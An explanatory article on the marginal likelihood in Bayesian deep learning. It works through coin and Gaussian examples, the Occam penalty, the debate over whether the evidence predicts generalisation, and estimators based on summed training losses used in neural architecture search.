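# The marginal likelihood as a predictor of generalisation in Bayesian deep learning, and the problem of estimating it

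## What the marginal likelihood is and why it penalises flexibility

The marginal likelihood of a statistical model, also called the evidence, is the probability the model assigns to a set of data before seeing any of it, averaged over every setting of the model's parameters. In 1939, Harold Jeffreys showed how to use it to choose between rival explanations of the same data. In Bayesian deep learning, which puts probability distributions over the weights of neural networks, researchers also use it to predict, from the training data alone, how well a network will do on new data.

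People disagree about whether the marginal likelihood can predict generalisation. The physicist David MacKay argued in the early 1990s that it can, and reported a strong correlation between the two on small networks. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argued that it measures something subtly different from generalisation and can even rank trained networks in the wrong order. Nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood of a realistic neural network exactly, so claims about it rest on estimates, and a poor estimate can make a theory look better or worse than it is.

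### Weights, prior and posterior

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights. We write w for the full list of weights. With w fixed, the network is a particular function from inputs to outputs.

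For each photograph, an image-labelling network with weights w outputs a probability for every possible label. The likelihood, written p(D | w), is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels across the whole training set D. This is the probability of the training labels given those weights. For a network that outputs a quantity such as a temperature, the usual likelihood assumes Gaussian noise around the output, so a high likelihood means small squared errors. Ordinary training looks for a single w that makes the likelihood high.

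A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over w instead. The prior, p(w), describes which weights are plausible before the data arrive. The posterior, p(w | D), describes which are plausible afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The default prior for every weight is a Gaussian centred on zero. The prior precision is one over its variance, so a high precision holds the weights close to zero. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the set of weights with the highest posterior density. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that looking for the MAP solution under a Gaussian prior amounts to training an ordinary network with a penalty on the squared weights. This penalty is called weight decay, and most practitioners use it, so they are already using a prior.

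The MAP solution makes predictions with a single set of weights, whereas the model average takes the mean of the network's output probabilities over all possible sets of weights, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability.

Generalisation means performance on new data from the same source as the training data. Two common measures of it are the error rate, which is the share of new cases that the network gets wrong, and the test log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The two measures can rank networks differently. If a network classifies a hundred new photographs of cats and dogs and gives the correct animal a probability of 60% every time, it makes no errors and its test log-likelihood is −0.51. A network that gives the correct animal a probability of 99.9% on ninety-nine of the photographs and 0.1% on the last makes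 one error, but its test log-likelihood is −0.07, which is much better. The marginal likelihood is itself a probability of data, so it is more directly related to the test log-likelihood than to the error rate.

### The definition, and ten tosses of a coin

In Bayes' rule the denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood. It does not depend on w, so anyone who wants only the posterior can treat it as a constant and forget about it. Written out, it is an integral over the prior:

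p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The integral is the average likelihood over weights drawn at random from the prior, without looking at the data. It is the probability that a model with weights drawn this way would produce exactly the training labels.

The marginal likelihood of a real training set is extremely small, so people report its natural logarithm, in nats. If two models differ by one nat, one gives the data about 2.718 times the probability that the other does. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is called the Bayes factor. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor equals the odds between them given the data.

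The integral is easy for a coin, which has one parameter, its probability θ of landing heads. In one model the coin is fair, so there is nothing to learn. In a more flexible model, θ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Suppose ten tosses produce a particular sequence containing eight heads. Under the fair coin, every sequence of ten has probability 1/1024. Under the uniform prior, the probability of this sequence is the integral of θ⁸(1 − θ)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/495. The flexible model therefore has about twice the marginal likelihood.

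If the sequence had contained five heads, the fair coin would still give it probability 1/1024, but the model with the uniform prior would give it only 1/2772. The fair coin would then be ahead by a factor of 2.7, almost exactly one nat, even though the flexible model includes the fair coin as a special case and so its best fit is always at least as good.

The example also shows how the two Bayesian ways of predicting differ. After eight heads in ten, the MAP solution under the uniform prior is a bias of 0.8, while the model average gives the next toss a 75% chance of heads because it includes less extreme biases that are still plausible given the data. After five heads in ten, the model average gives 50%, the same as the fair coin. The two models then make identical predictions for the next toss, but their marginal likelihoods differ by a factor of 2.7. Neural networks that make the same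 predictions can also have different marginal likelihoods, and the differences are far larger.

### Fit minus penalty

Why the flexible model pays at all becomes clear from a short piece of algebra. Rearrange Bayes' rule so that p(D) stands alone, and take logarithms:

log p(D) = log p(D | w) − log [ p(w | D) / p(w) ]

There is no w on the left. The right-hand side must therefore come to the same total whichever weights one puts in, and it must also come to that total when averaged over the posterior:

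log p(D) = (average of log p(D | w) over the posterior) − KL(posterior, prior)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the posterior average of the log ratio of posterior to prior density. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It grows when the posterior moves to a region where the prior had little probability, and when the posterior becomes narrow compared with the prior. This term is the complexity penalty, often called the Occam factor after the maxim against needless assumptions. It follows exactly from the definition of the marginal likelihood.

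For eight heads, the uniform-prior model has an average log-likelihood of −5.46 and a divergence of 0.75. Subtracting the divergence gives −6.20, the logarithm of 1/495, up to rounding. The fair coin has a log-likelihood of −6.93 and no penalty, because it has no parameter whose distribution could change. Flexibility therefore improves the fit by about 1.48 nats and adds a penalty of 0.75. With five heads, the flexible model's average log-likelihood is −7.37, worse than the fair coin's −6.93, because the posterior still includes biases that fit the data less well than one half does. The divergence lowers the flexible model's score by a further 0.56.

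Lotfi and colleagues warn that the first term of this identity averages the performance of individual weight settings, whereas people predict with the model average. In a network whose posterior covers several quite different solutions, the pooled prediction can be much better than that of a typical member, and the fit term doesn't reward this diversity. MacKay had noticed a related mismatch. The usual test error measures only the single most probable fit, while the evidence concerns the whole posterior around it, so he thought the evidence would probably correlate better with a test error averaged over the posterior. The warning about the fit term is fair, but the same marginal likelihood can also be written as a product of model-average predictions, each for one data point given those before it, so it does reflect the model average. The identity shows that the marginal likelihood depends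 only on fit to the training data and the posterior's distance from the prior.

### Two pictures of the penalty

The standard picture of the penalty comes from MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, a 1992 paper on fitting curves to noisy points. Imagine a model with one parameter and a prior spread evenly over a wide interval. The data arrive, and the posterior contracts to a narrow peak. The area under the peak is roughly its height times its width, which gives

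marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The coin obeys this nicely. The best-fitting bias for eight heads, 0.8, gives the sequence a probability of 1/149. The marginal likelihood is 1/495. The ratio is 0.30, as though the data had ruled out 70% of the biases that the prior allowed and left the remaining 30% about equally good. (In nats that penalty is 1.20, where the exact identity gave 0.75. The width picture starts from the best fit and the identity from the average fit, so the split between fit and penalty falls in a different place. The totals agree.)

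MacKay describes such a model as a collection of equivalent submodels, only one of which is consistent with the data. The Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels, so it is smaller for a model that fits only when its parameters are finely tuned than for one that fits over a broad range of settings. With many parameters the widths become volumes, which MacKay estimated from the curvature of the posterior at its peak.

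His other explanation considers datasets instead of parameters. Before any data arrive, a model assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and these probabilities sum to one. A model that can produce many different datasets must therefore give each of them less probability on average. Ten coin tosses have only 1024 possible datasets, so all their probabilities fit in a small table.

| Heads in ten tosses | Number of sequences | Each sequence, fair coin | Each sequence, uniform prior |
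|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 1/1024 | 1/495 |
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 1/1024 | 1/110 |
| 0 or 10 | 2 | 1/1024 | 1/11 |

The fair coin assigns higher probability to 912 of the 1024 sequences. The uniform prior assigns higher probability to the other 112, and its advantage is largest, a factor of 93, for all heads and all tails. Because each model's probabilities sum to one, the uniform prior must assign less probability to the balanced sequences. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Bayesian model choice* give a more extreme example with dice. Someone picks at random between a ten-sided die and a million-sided die, rolls it, and announces a 5. The probability of a 5 is one in ten with the small die and one in a million with the large one, so the small die is more likely by a factor of 100,000.

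If one of the models under comparison generated the data, with parameters drawn from its own prior, then its log marginal likelihood is at least as high as that of any other fixed model, on average over the datasets it could generate. This is because the average gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over datasets, which is never negative. MacKay used this result to answer the worry that the method might systematically reject the true model. For ten tosses of a fair coin, the average gap is 0.52 nats in favour of the fair model, but the wrong model still scores higher on 112 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or about 11% of the time. The result also does not cover comparisons in which every model is wrong, which is the usual situation for neural networks.

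The dataset picture also reveals a loophole. A model that gives probability one to exactly the sequence that occurred has a marginal likelihood of 1, higher than any model that gives some probability to other sequences. MacKay calls this the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, a name he credits to E. T. Jaynes. He answers that it belongs to a huge class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible dataset, which must share their prior plausibility. With ten tosses there are 1024 Sure Things, and an equal mixture of them gives any particular sequence probability 1/1024, the same as the fair coin. This answer works if people keep track of how many hypotheses they could have proposed. It offers less protection when someone shapes the prior after looking at the data.

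### The penalty falls on functions

The marginal likelihood does not penalise models simply for having many parameters. This matters for neural networks because a penalty on the raw number of weights would heavily penalise nearly every network now in use.

A model can gain parameters without any change in its marginal likelihood. The model y = wx, with w drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1, describes a line through the origin. If we replace w by the sum of a million weights, each drawn independently from a Gaussian of variance one millionth, the sum also has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The prior over lines is the same, so the marginal likelihood of every dataset is too. Adding a million weights that have no effect on the output also leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged. The data contain no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior and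 they add nothing to the divergence between posterior and prior.

Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin with a polynomial that has a hundred powers of x, where every coefficient has the same Gaussian prior. If the data lie on such a line, both models can fit them, but the polynomial has a far lower marginal likelihood. Its prior spreads over such a wide range of functions that coefficients drawn from it almost never produce anything like a straight line.

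In *Occam's Razor*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani fitted 24 noisy observations of a step function with sums of sine and cosine waves, adding higher and higher frequencies. When the prior let every frequency have coefficients of similar size, the marginal likelihood rose, peaked at around six frequencies and then fell. This is the textbook pattern, in which models that are too simple or too complex score lower. They then changed the prior so that its precision grew as the cube of the frequency, which makes large high-frequency coefficients improbable. Under this prior, once there were enough frequencies, adding more changed neither the marginal likelihood nor the predictions. The predictions also looked more sensible than those of the six-frequency model preferred under the original prior, which had predicted a spurious dip with high confidence in a gap between the data points.

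When the same researchers fixed the number of frequencies at 200 and varied how steeply the precision grew with frequency, the marginal likelihood had a clear peak at roughly the cubic rate. It still penalised flexibility, but the penalty now depended on how rough the functions were and no longer on the number of parameters.

MacKay's curve-fitting paper shows both behaviours. With polynomials, the evidence peaked and then declined gently as he added terms. With evenly spaced, bell-shaped bumps of a fixed width, it levelled off, because adding more bumps of the same width to the same interval hardly enlarges the set of curves they can make. The Edinburgh notes describe the opposite extreme, a model with a million bumps so narrow that most of them touch no data point. That model learns almost nothing between observations and has lower evidence than nearly any alternative on well-behaved data.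 The notes attribute this to the narrowness of the bumps rather than their number.

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that if a neural network has one hidden layer and a suitably scaled prior over its weights, its distribution over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the layer grows wider. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Later work extended this result to deep networks. As the number of weights goes to infinity, the distribution over functions converges, so the marginal likelihood of any fixed dataset converges too. Gaussian process regression with Gaussian noise is also one of the few cases where the marginal likelihood has an exact formula.

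A bigger model still requires choosing a prior under which the extra weights do no harm. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point in an exchange with MacKay, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011). He said he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model, but the crudeness of his models usually stops him, since bigger models need bigger prior distributions. For a network with millions of weights, hardly anyone can say which functions a given prior makes probable, yet the marginal likelihood depends directly on that prior.

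### What a vague prior costs

Lotfi and colleagues' first worked example, a model with one parameter, shows a drawback of the penalty. Data points come from a Gaussian with unknown mean u and variance 1, and the prior on u is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance s². If s² is large, the prior allows the mean to be almost anywhere.

For N data points with sample mean m, the part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on s² is

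−½ log(1 + N s²) − N m² / (2 (1 + N s²))

If 100 points have a sample mean of exactly zero, only the first term matters. It is −2.31 when s² = 1 and −4.61 when s² = 100. Widening the prior therefore lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.3 nats, which reduces the marginal likelihood by a factor of ten. The width picture would suggest the same factor, because the prior is ten times as wide and the posterior has barely changed. Raising s² to 10,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by another 2.3 nats, and it keeps falling without limit as s² grows.

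Meanwhile, the predictions barely change, because a hundred observations outweigh either prior. The model average for the next point is a Gaussian centred on zero, with variance 1.0099 when s² = 1 and 1.0100 when s² = 100. If the true mean is zero, the difference in test log-likelihood is about half a millionth of a nat per new point.

A wider prior can also have the higher marginal likelihood. If the sample mean had been 5, the second term would matter, and s² = 100 would beat s² = 1 by about 10 nats, a factor of more than 20,000, because a mean of 5 is very improbable under a prior of variance 1. Yet the two models would predict means of 4.95 and 5.00, a difference of little practical importance. In both versions of the example, the marginal likelihoods differ greatly even though the two models generalise almost equally well.

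Lotfi and colleagues also construct a prior, centred on 2 with variance 0.07, that leads to a poor fit but has a higher marginal likelihood than another prior whose fit is good. So the marginal likelihood can differ greatly between models that predict equally well, and it can also be higher for the worse predictor. MacKay acknowledged the first problem in 1992, noting that if two models happen to arrive at the same best fit, they will have the same generalisation error, but the one that was more complex beforehand will typically have the smaller marginal likelihood.

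The marginal likelihood's sensitivity to the prior is not a defect when the aim is to test the prior. Someone who says in advance that u lies within a unit or so of zero, and is right, has made a bolder prediction than someone who allowed for anything within ten units, and deserves more credit. Lotfi and colleagues accept this and do not count the sensitivity as a fault. They object to using the marginal likelihood to judge generalisation, because it is the probability that the prior would generate the training data, whereas generalisation depends on the probability that the posterior gives to new data. When scientists compare fixed hypotheses, such as general relativity and an undiscovered planet as explanations for Mercury's odd orbit, they are testing the prior. In machine learning, people mostly use the prior to get a posterior, and they care about how well that posterior predicts.

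That argument seems right, but how much it matters in practice is unclear. The discrepancy is a few nats in the coin and Gaussian examples, whereas two architectures could differ by thousands of nats on a real dataset with tens of thousands of labels. But a network also has millions of weights, each with a prior width that someone picked for convenience, and small penalties per weight add up.

### Three things "predicting generalisation" can mean

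Some of the disagreement comes from people using one phrase for three different claims.

A bound is a ceiling on the error on new data, computed from the training data, that holds with high probability over the draw of the training sample. The marginal likelihood appears in theorems of this type called PAC-Bayes bounds. A valid bound can be of little use, for example if it guarantees only that a network will be wrong on fewer than 90% of new cases. Bounds also don't show which of two networks has the smaller error. If one network has a bound of 30% and another a bound of 40%, their true errors could still be 8% and 5% respectively.

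Ranking models by marginal likelihood requires no guarantee about test error, only that the order be roughly right. Among twenty trained networks of different depths and widths, the one with the highest marginal likelihood should have the lowest test error, and across the rest, test error should roughly rise as marginal likelihood falls. Experiments can settle whether this holds in each case, usually with a correlation coefficient, so no theorem is necessary. But as the Gaussian example shows, if the networks' priors differ in vagueness, the ranking may reflect the priors more than the networks.

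Tuning stays within a single architecture and adjusts its hyperparameters, which are the settings that ordinary training leaves alone, such as the prior precision or the assumed noise level. Only the location of the marginal likelihood's peak matters, not how far the score falls on either side. The Gaussian example is therefore much less of a problem for tuning. With a sample mean of 5, the marginal likelihood is highest at s² of about 25, which is a good choice. The score exaggerates how much worse s² = 10,000 would be, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good setting. Problems begin when there are so many adjustable settings that the prior itself can be fitted to the data, which brings back the problem of the Sure Thing.

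Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, a method might tune weight decay well but choose poorly between two architectures.

### MacKay's proposal

In two 1992 papers and a shorter conference paper, MacKay proposed that people who train neural networks should compute the marginal likelihood, rather than ignore it as a constant, and use it both to rank models and to tune them. They could use it to choose the number of hidden units, set the rate of weight decay, compare different kinds of weight decay, and even compare a network with a rival method such as splines. He acknowledged that the basic framework came from Stephen Gull and John Skilling, who had developed it for image reconstruction.

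The marginal likelihood is attractive because it can compare networks using the training data alone. Most people instead hold back part of the data as a validation set and pick the network that does best on it. This leaves less data for training, and the resulting score is noisy. In one of MacKay's curve-fitting demonstrations, the best amount of smoothing differed between two separate test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, by more than the width of the interval that the marginal likelihood gave from the training points alone. Cross-validation, which repeats the process with different parts of the data held back, uses the data better but requires training many times, and with more than a handful of continuous settings there are too many combinations to try.

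MacKay later listed several advantages of the marginal likelihood. It allows all the data to be used for both fitting and comparison, and weight decay can be adjusted during training. The objective does not have the noise of a cross-validation score. It also has a gradient with respect to the settings, so many of them can be tuned at once, just as training tunes the weights. These advantages are especially useful when there is little data or there are many settings to choose.

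In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay compared a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. As expected, the networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error. But he called the correlation between test error and his estimate of the log evidence "extremely good".

The correlation between the evidence and the test error became much poorer when MacKay forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, a scheme he considered inconsistent for a network whose layers do different things. He took this as a strength. If the evidence and the test error disagree, he argued, something is wrong with the model's assumptions, and the sensible response is to look for a better prior. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, therefore claims a good correlation only for models "well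 matched to a problem". A sceptic could reply that this makes the claim hard to refute, since any failure is blamed on the prior rather than the evidence. The approach also still needs a test set, because noticing the disagreement requires measuring the test error.

He wrote that people really want to know how well each model will generalise, but that a theoretical connection between generalisation and the evidence was "not yet established".

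## The marginal likelihood as a score for predicting data in sequence

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole dataset is the probability of the first point, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(D) = p(d₁) × p(d₂ | d₁) × p(d₃ | d₁, d₂) × … × p(dₙ | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a model average. To get the third factor, we update the prior on the first two points and average the probability of the third point over the resulting posterior. For an image classifier, the points are labels, and each label is predicted from its image. The marginal likelihood therefore measures how well the model predicts the training labels in sequence, with the posterior updated after each one.

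Suppose the coin from the last section lands heads eight times and then tails twice. Under the uniform prior, after h heads in n tosses, the next toss lands heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The eight heads therefore have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9, and their product cancels to 1/9. The first tail has probability 1/10 and the second has 2/11. Multiplying these by the 1/9 for the heads gives 1/495, as before.

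If the two tails come first, they have probabilities 1/2 and 2/3, and the probabilities of the eight heads that follow rise from 1/4 to 8/11. The product is again 1/495. The order affects when the model predicts badly, but not the product.

The product also explains why the two models differ by a factor of 2.7 in marginal likelihood after five heads in ten tosses, even though they agree about the eleventh. The difference comes entirely from their predictions for the first ten tosses. After a single head, for instance, the uniform-prior model gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. In a balanced sequence, such uneven predictions lower the product more than they raise it.

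### The area under a learning curve

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per data point. Plotting each term against the number of points already used for training gives a learning curve, and the log marginal likelihood is the signed area between this curve and zero. This area is never positive for a classifier, because the probability of a label can't exceed one, but it can be positive for a regression model, because probability densities can.

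When one more point arrives, the log marginal likelihood changes by the log-probability that the current model average gives to that point. Averaged over new points from the same source, this change is exactly the expected test log-likelihood of the model average. The test log-likelihood is therefore the height of the learning curve at its right-hand end, while the log marginal likelihood is the area under the whole curve. For example, suppose a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 has given eight heads in ten tosses. The log marginal likelihood so far is −6.20 for the uniform-prior model and −6.93 for the fair-coin model, and the expected changes on the next toss are −0.51 and −0.69 respectively.

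Ranking two models by the height of their curves can therefore give a different order from ranking them by area, but only if the curves cross. How much an early deficit matters depends on how the models compare later. If one classifier ends up better by 0.01 nats per label, it gains 500 nats over 50,000 labels, enough to make up for a very bad start. If the two models end up almost equally good, the early terms determine which one has the higher marginal likelihood.

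Singular learning theory, a theory of models in which many weight settings can give the same function, suggests how early those terms might be. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, summarise its prediction that the expected excess loss on the next point, above the lowest level the model can reach, falls as λ/n for large n, where λ is a constant for the problem. The sum of these excess losses grows like λ log n, so about half of it comes from the first √n points, or roughly the first 224 of 50,000 training images. The formula is unreliable for so few points, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that predictions made with very little data could decide which of two similar networks scores higher.

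### Cross-validation over every held-out size

The order of the training points is usually arbitrary, so it makes sense to average the learning curve over all possible orders. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, showed that this turns the marginal likelihood into a form of cross-validation. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds back p of the n points, trains on the rest, and records the average log-probability of a held-back point, averaged again over every way of choosing the p points. Write this score S(p). Their result is

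log p(D) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

This holds because S(p) is the average log-probability of one point given n − p others, which is the height of the averaged learning curve after n − p points, and adding up the heights gives the area. For ten tosses with eight heads, leave-one-out cross-validation gives the uniform-prior model −0.60 per toss. Leaving out all ten gives −0.69, because with no training data the model assigns heads and tails equal probability. The ten scores add up to −6.20.

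Checking every possible held-out set from n tosses separately would take 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or 1,023 for ten tosses. The integral over the prior covers them all in a single calculation, when it can be computed.

Fong and Holmes also proved that, within the family of scores they considered, only the log-probability gives a total that does not depend on the order of the data. The number of correct guesses, for example, does depend on the order. If eight heads are followed by two tails, someone who always guesses the more probable side is right seven times, and the two sides are equally probable on one toss. If the tails come first, the same person is right six times, and the two sides are equally probable on two tosses.

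The marginal likelihood gives equal weight to every held-out size, whereas people who cross-validate usually choose to hold out a small part of the data, because they want to know how the model will do when trained on nearly all of it. Someone can therefore trust cross-validation without trusting the marginal likelihood. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes the marginal likelihood's scheme as choosing the number of held-out points uniformly at random and then choosing a split of that size at random. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data for training. The last term, S(n), uses no training data and depends entirely on the prior.

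Fong and Holmes demonstrated the effect of the prior by drawing 100 points from a straight line with noise and comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 0.1 on the linear and quadratic coefficients, the log marginal likelihoods were −158.8, −155.6 and −156.1, so the line correctly scored highest. With a variance of 10,000 they were −158.8, −160.8 and −166.9, and the constant scored highest. The prior mattered much less when they scored only predictions based on at least 90 of the 100 points, rescaled to the full dataset. The same change in variance then moved the line's score only from −149.27 to −149.35, and the line still scored highest. Leaving out the early predictions gives a version of the conditional marginal likelihood.

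### Do faster learners score higher?

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) used the product form to argue that models that train faster will have a higher marginal likelihood, because they give high probability to the data after seeing only a few points. They defined training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior. If this were right, it would connect the marginal likelihood to other researchers' earlier observation that ordinary neural networks that train quickly often generalise well.

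Lotfi and colleagues found a counterexample using the Gaussian data from the last section. They gave one model a broad prior on the mean and the other the narrow, badly placed prior described there. The model with the broad prior needs fewer points to predict accurately, but it has the lower marginal likelihood because its first prediction is so poor. They observed that Lyle and colleagues' claim seems to assume that all models make the same first prediction, which is not generally true.

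An example with round numbers, different from theirs, shows how persistent the effect can be. Suppose the true mean is 0, the broad prior is centred on 0 with variance 10,000, and the narrow prior is centred on 1 with variance 0.1. The table gives the log-density each model assigns to the next point, averaged over possible datasets.

| Point | Broad prior | Narrow prior | Narrow prior's total lead |
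|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −5.52 | −1.88 | 3.65 |
| 2nd | −1.77 | −1.80 | 3.61 |
| 3rd | −1.62 | −1.75 | 3.48 |
| 11th | −1.47 | −1.55 | 2.58 |
| 101st | −1.42 | −1.43 | 1.11 |

From the second point onwards, the model with the broad prior predicts better at every step, but it never catches up. The two models' predictions converge as the data accumulate, so it gains less at each step, and on average the narrow prior's lead settles at about 0.76 nats.

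In another of Lotfi and colleagues' examples, the faster learner does catch up in marginal likelihood, but late. They generated data from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that had all nine with one that had only the lowest three, giving every coefficient the same prior. The nine-frequency model predicted better beyond about 50 points, but at 100 points its log marginal likelihood was only 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, and the smaller model stayed ahead until there were 297 points. The delay came from the prior, which didn't reflect that the true coefficients shrank with frequency. When they gave the nine-frequency model a prior that shrank in the same way, it predicted well with both little data and plenty, and its marginal likelihood at 100 points was comparable to the smaller model's.

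The claim is true if "faster" is defined by the area under the curve, but only because it then restates the product form. If one model predicts at least as well as another at every stage, starting with the first point, its marginal likelihood is at least as high. If the curves cross, we have to compare the areas under them, because knowing which model reaches a given accuracy first is not enough. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reworks the argument, explicitly distinguishes this area from the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss.

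### From posterior samples to training losses

The area is still useful if measuring it takes little compute. Lyle and colleagues proposed estimating it one point at a time. For each new point, their method draws a set of weights from the posterior given the earlier points and computes the log-probability of the new point under those weights. The estimate is the sum of these log-probabilities over all points. With several draws per point, the method averages the log-probabilities for each point before summing.

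This estimate is too low on average, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The shortfall is the sum, over all points, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior before each point to the posterior after it. The shortfall is therefore larger for a model that learns a lot from each point than for one that learns little.

In the coin example, this shortfall reverses the ranking of the two models. For eight heads followed by two tails, the estimator's average value for the uniform-prior model is −7.48, whereas the true value is −6.20. The estimate for the fair coin is exactly right at −6.93, because that model has no unknown parameter. Lyle and colleagues' second version averages the probabilities over several draws before taking the logarithm. Its shortfall shrinks as the number of draws grows, so with enough draws it would rank the models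 correctly.

Drawing from the posterior is hard for most models, but Matthews and colleagues showed how to do it for linear regression with ordinary training. One draws starting weights from the prior, then runs gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, until it converges. In the noiseless case, with at least as many weights as data points, the final weights are an exact draw from the posterior. With noisy data, one also adds random noise to the targets and a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. To estimate the marginal likelihood, one records the squared error on the next point before adding that point to the training set, trains to convergence again, and repeats. The estimate is the sum of these errors, up to a scale factor and a constant.

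The same reasoning applies to neural networks in the limit of infinite width, if they are trained with a version of gradient descent that He and colleagues devised in 2020. In that limit, the method produces exact draws from the posterior of a Gaussian process. The sum of losses then estimates a lower bound on that Gaussian process's log marginal likelihood.

In these two settings the experiments came out as the theory predicts. One task had 30 data points and 30 features, of which only the first 15 carried information about the target. The true marginal likelihood and all the estimates of it were highest for the model with exactly 15 features. They also agreed on the best model in two other linear problems, where the models differed in the width of the prior or the frequency of the features. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, an infinitely wide convolutional network, which looks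 for the same local patterns all over an image, scored higher than an infinitely wide network without that structure. These tests show that the estimator can track the marginal likelihood, but they give little evidence about whether the marginal likelihood tracks test error on harder problems.

### The step to ordinary networks

People train ordinary networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of data and makes many passes, called epochs, through the training set. Lyle and colleagues conjectured that the sum of the training losses during this process would predict generalisation for these networks too. They reasoned that a batch's loss falls quickly when updates made on other batches also reduce it, much as a Bayesian model's next prediction improves when earlier data points were informative.

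Lyle identifies two ways this analogy fails. Standard training follows a single set of weights, with no posterior to average over. It also reuses the same data, so after the first epoch the training loss is no longer a loss on new points. The analogy is closer during the first epoch, when each batch is new to the network and its loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss at that moment. The sum of these losses over the first epoch is therefore a score for sequential prediction, but the predictions come from stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule, so the sum need not be close to the marginal likelihood.

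Lyle and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using a handful of networks of different depths and widths. Averaged over ten runs, the summed training loss correlated strongly with the test loss. A linear layer trained to combine the networks' outputs also gave more weight to networks with lower test error. They called the evidence preliminary.

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*. Architecture search means looking through many network designs for a good one, and fully training every candidate takes a lot of compute. Ru and colleagues tested how well the sum of training losses, computed partway through training, ranked designs by their final test accuracy. Their candidates included 6,466 designs from a public benchmark called NASBench-201 and 50,000 residual networks,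 a common type of image classifier. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. With at most half the full training time, their preferred versions of the sum beat every alternative they tried, including the usual shortcut of stopping early and checking validation accuracy, on every set of designs.

In one experiment they chose among 69 settings of a program that wires networks at random. After 10 of the 250 training epochs, the rank correlation with final accuracy was already 0.85. In another, the candidate designs inherited their weights from one large shared network and trained for only 100 more batches:

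| Designs | Method of training the shared network | Summed training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASBench-201 | RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| NASBench-201 | FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NASBench-201 | MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DARTS | RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The last two columns are rank correlations with final test accuracy, and DARTS is another, much larger family of designs. The gain in the accuracy of the chosen networks was smaller. In the first row, the ten designs ranked highest by summed loss averaged 92.7% test accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the ten ranked highest by validation accuracy.

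These results are good for a practical shortcut but weak evidence about the marginal likelihood. When Ru and colleagues varied how many recent epochs to include in the sum, using only the latest epoch was consistently best, whereas the marginal likelihood depends on the whole curve, including the start. A sum over all epochs, with older ones slightly discounted, did better when the training budget was very short, so the early losses carried some information. But in both versions, nearly all the losses came from data the network had already seen.

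The comparison with validation losses also fits poorly with the Bayesian explanation. Validation losses are computed on data the network has not trained on, as in the product form, so their sum should be a closer analogue of the marginal likelihood than the sum of training losses, yet it ranked the designs less well. Part of the reason is that Ru and colleagues were predicting accuracy, which diverges from log-probability as networks grow overconfident about their mistakes. In one example of three designs, the one with the best validation accuracy, 70%, had the worst validation loss.

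Lyle's thesis offers a simpler explanation, which is that validation accuracy fluctuates from one epoch to the next, whereas a training loss averaged over a whole epoch gives a steadier ranking. The training loss is biased because the network has already seen the data, but Lyle found this bias to be small compared with the noise in validation accuracy. In several networks, an update on one batch changed the loss on other training data and on test data by almost the same amount, even after several epochs. If this explanation is right, the method would work even if the sum were unrelated to a marginal likelihood.

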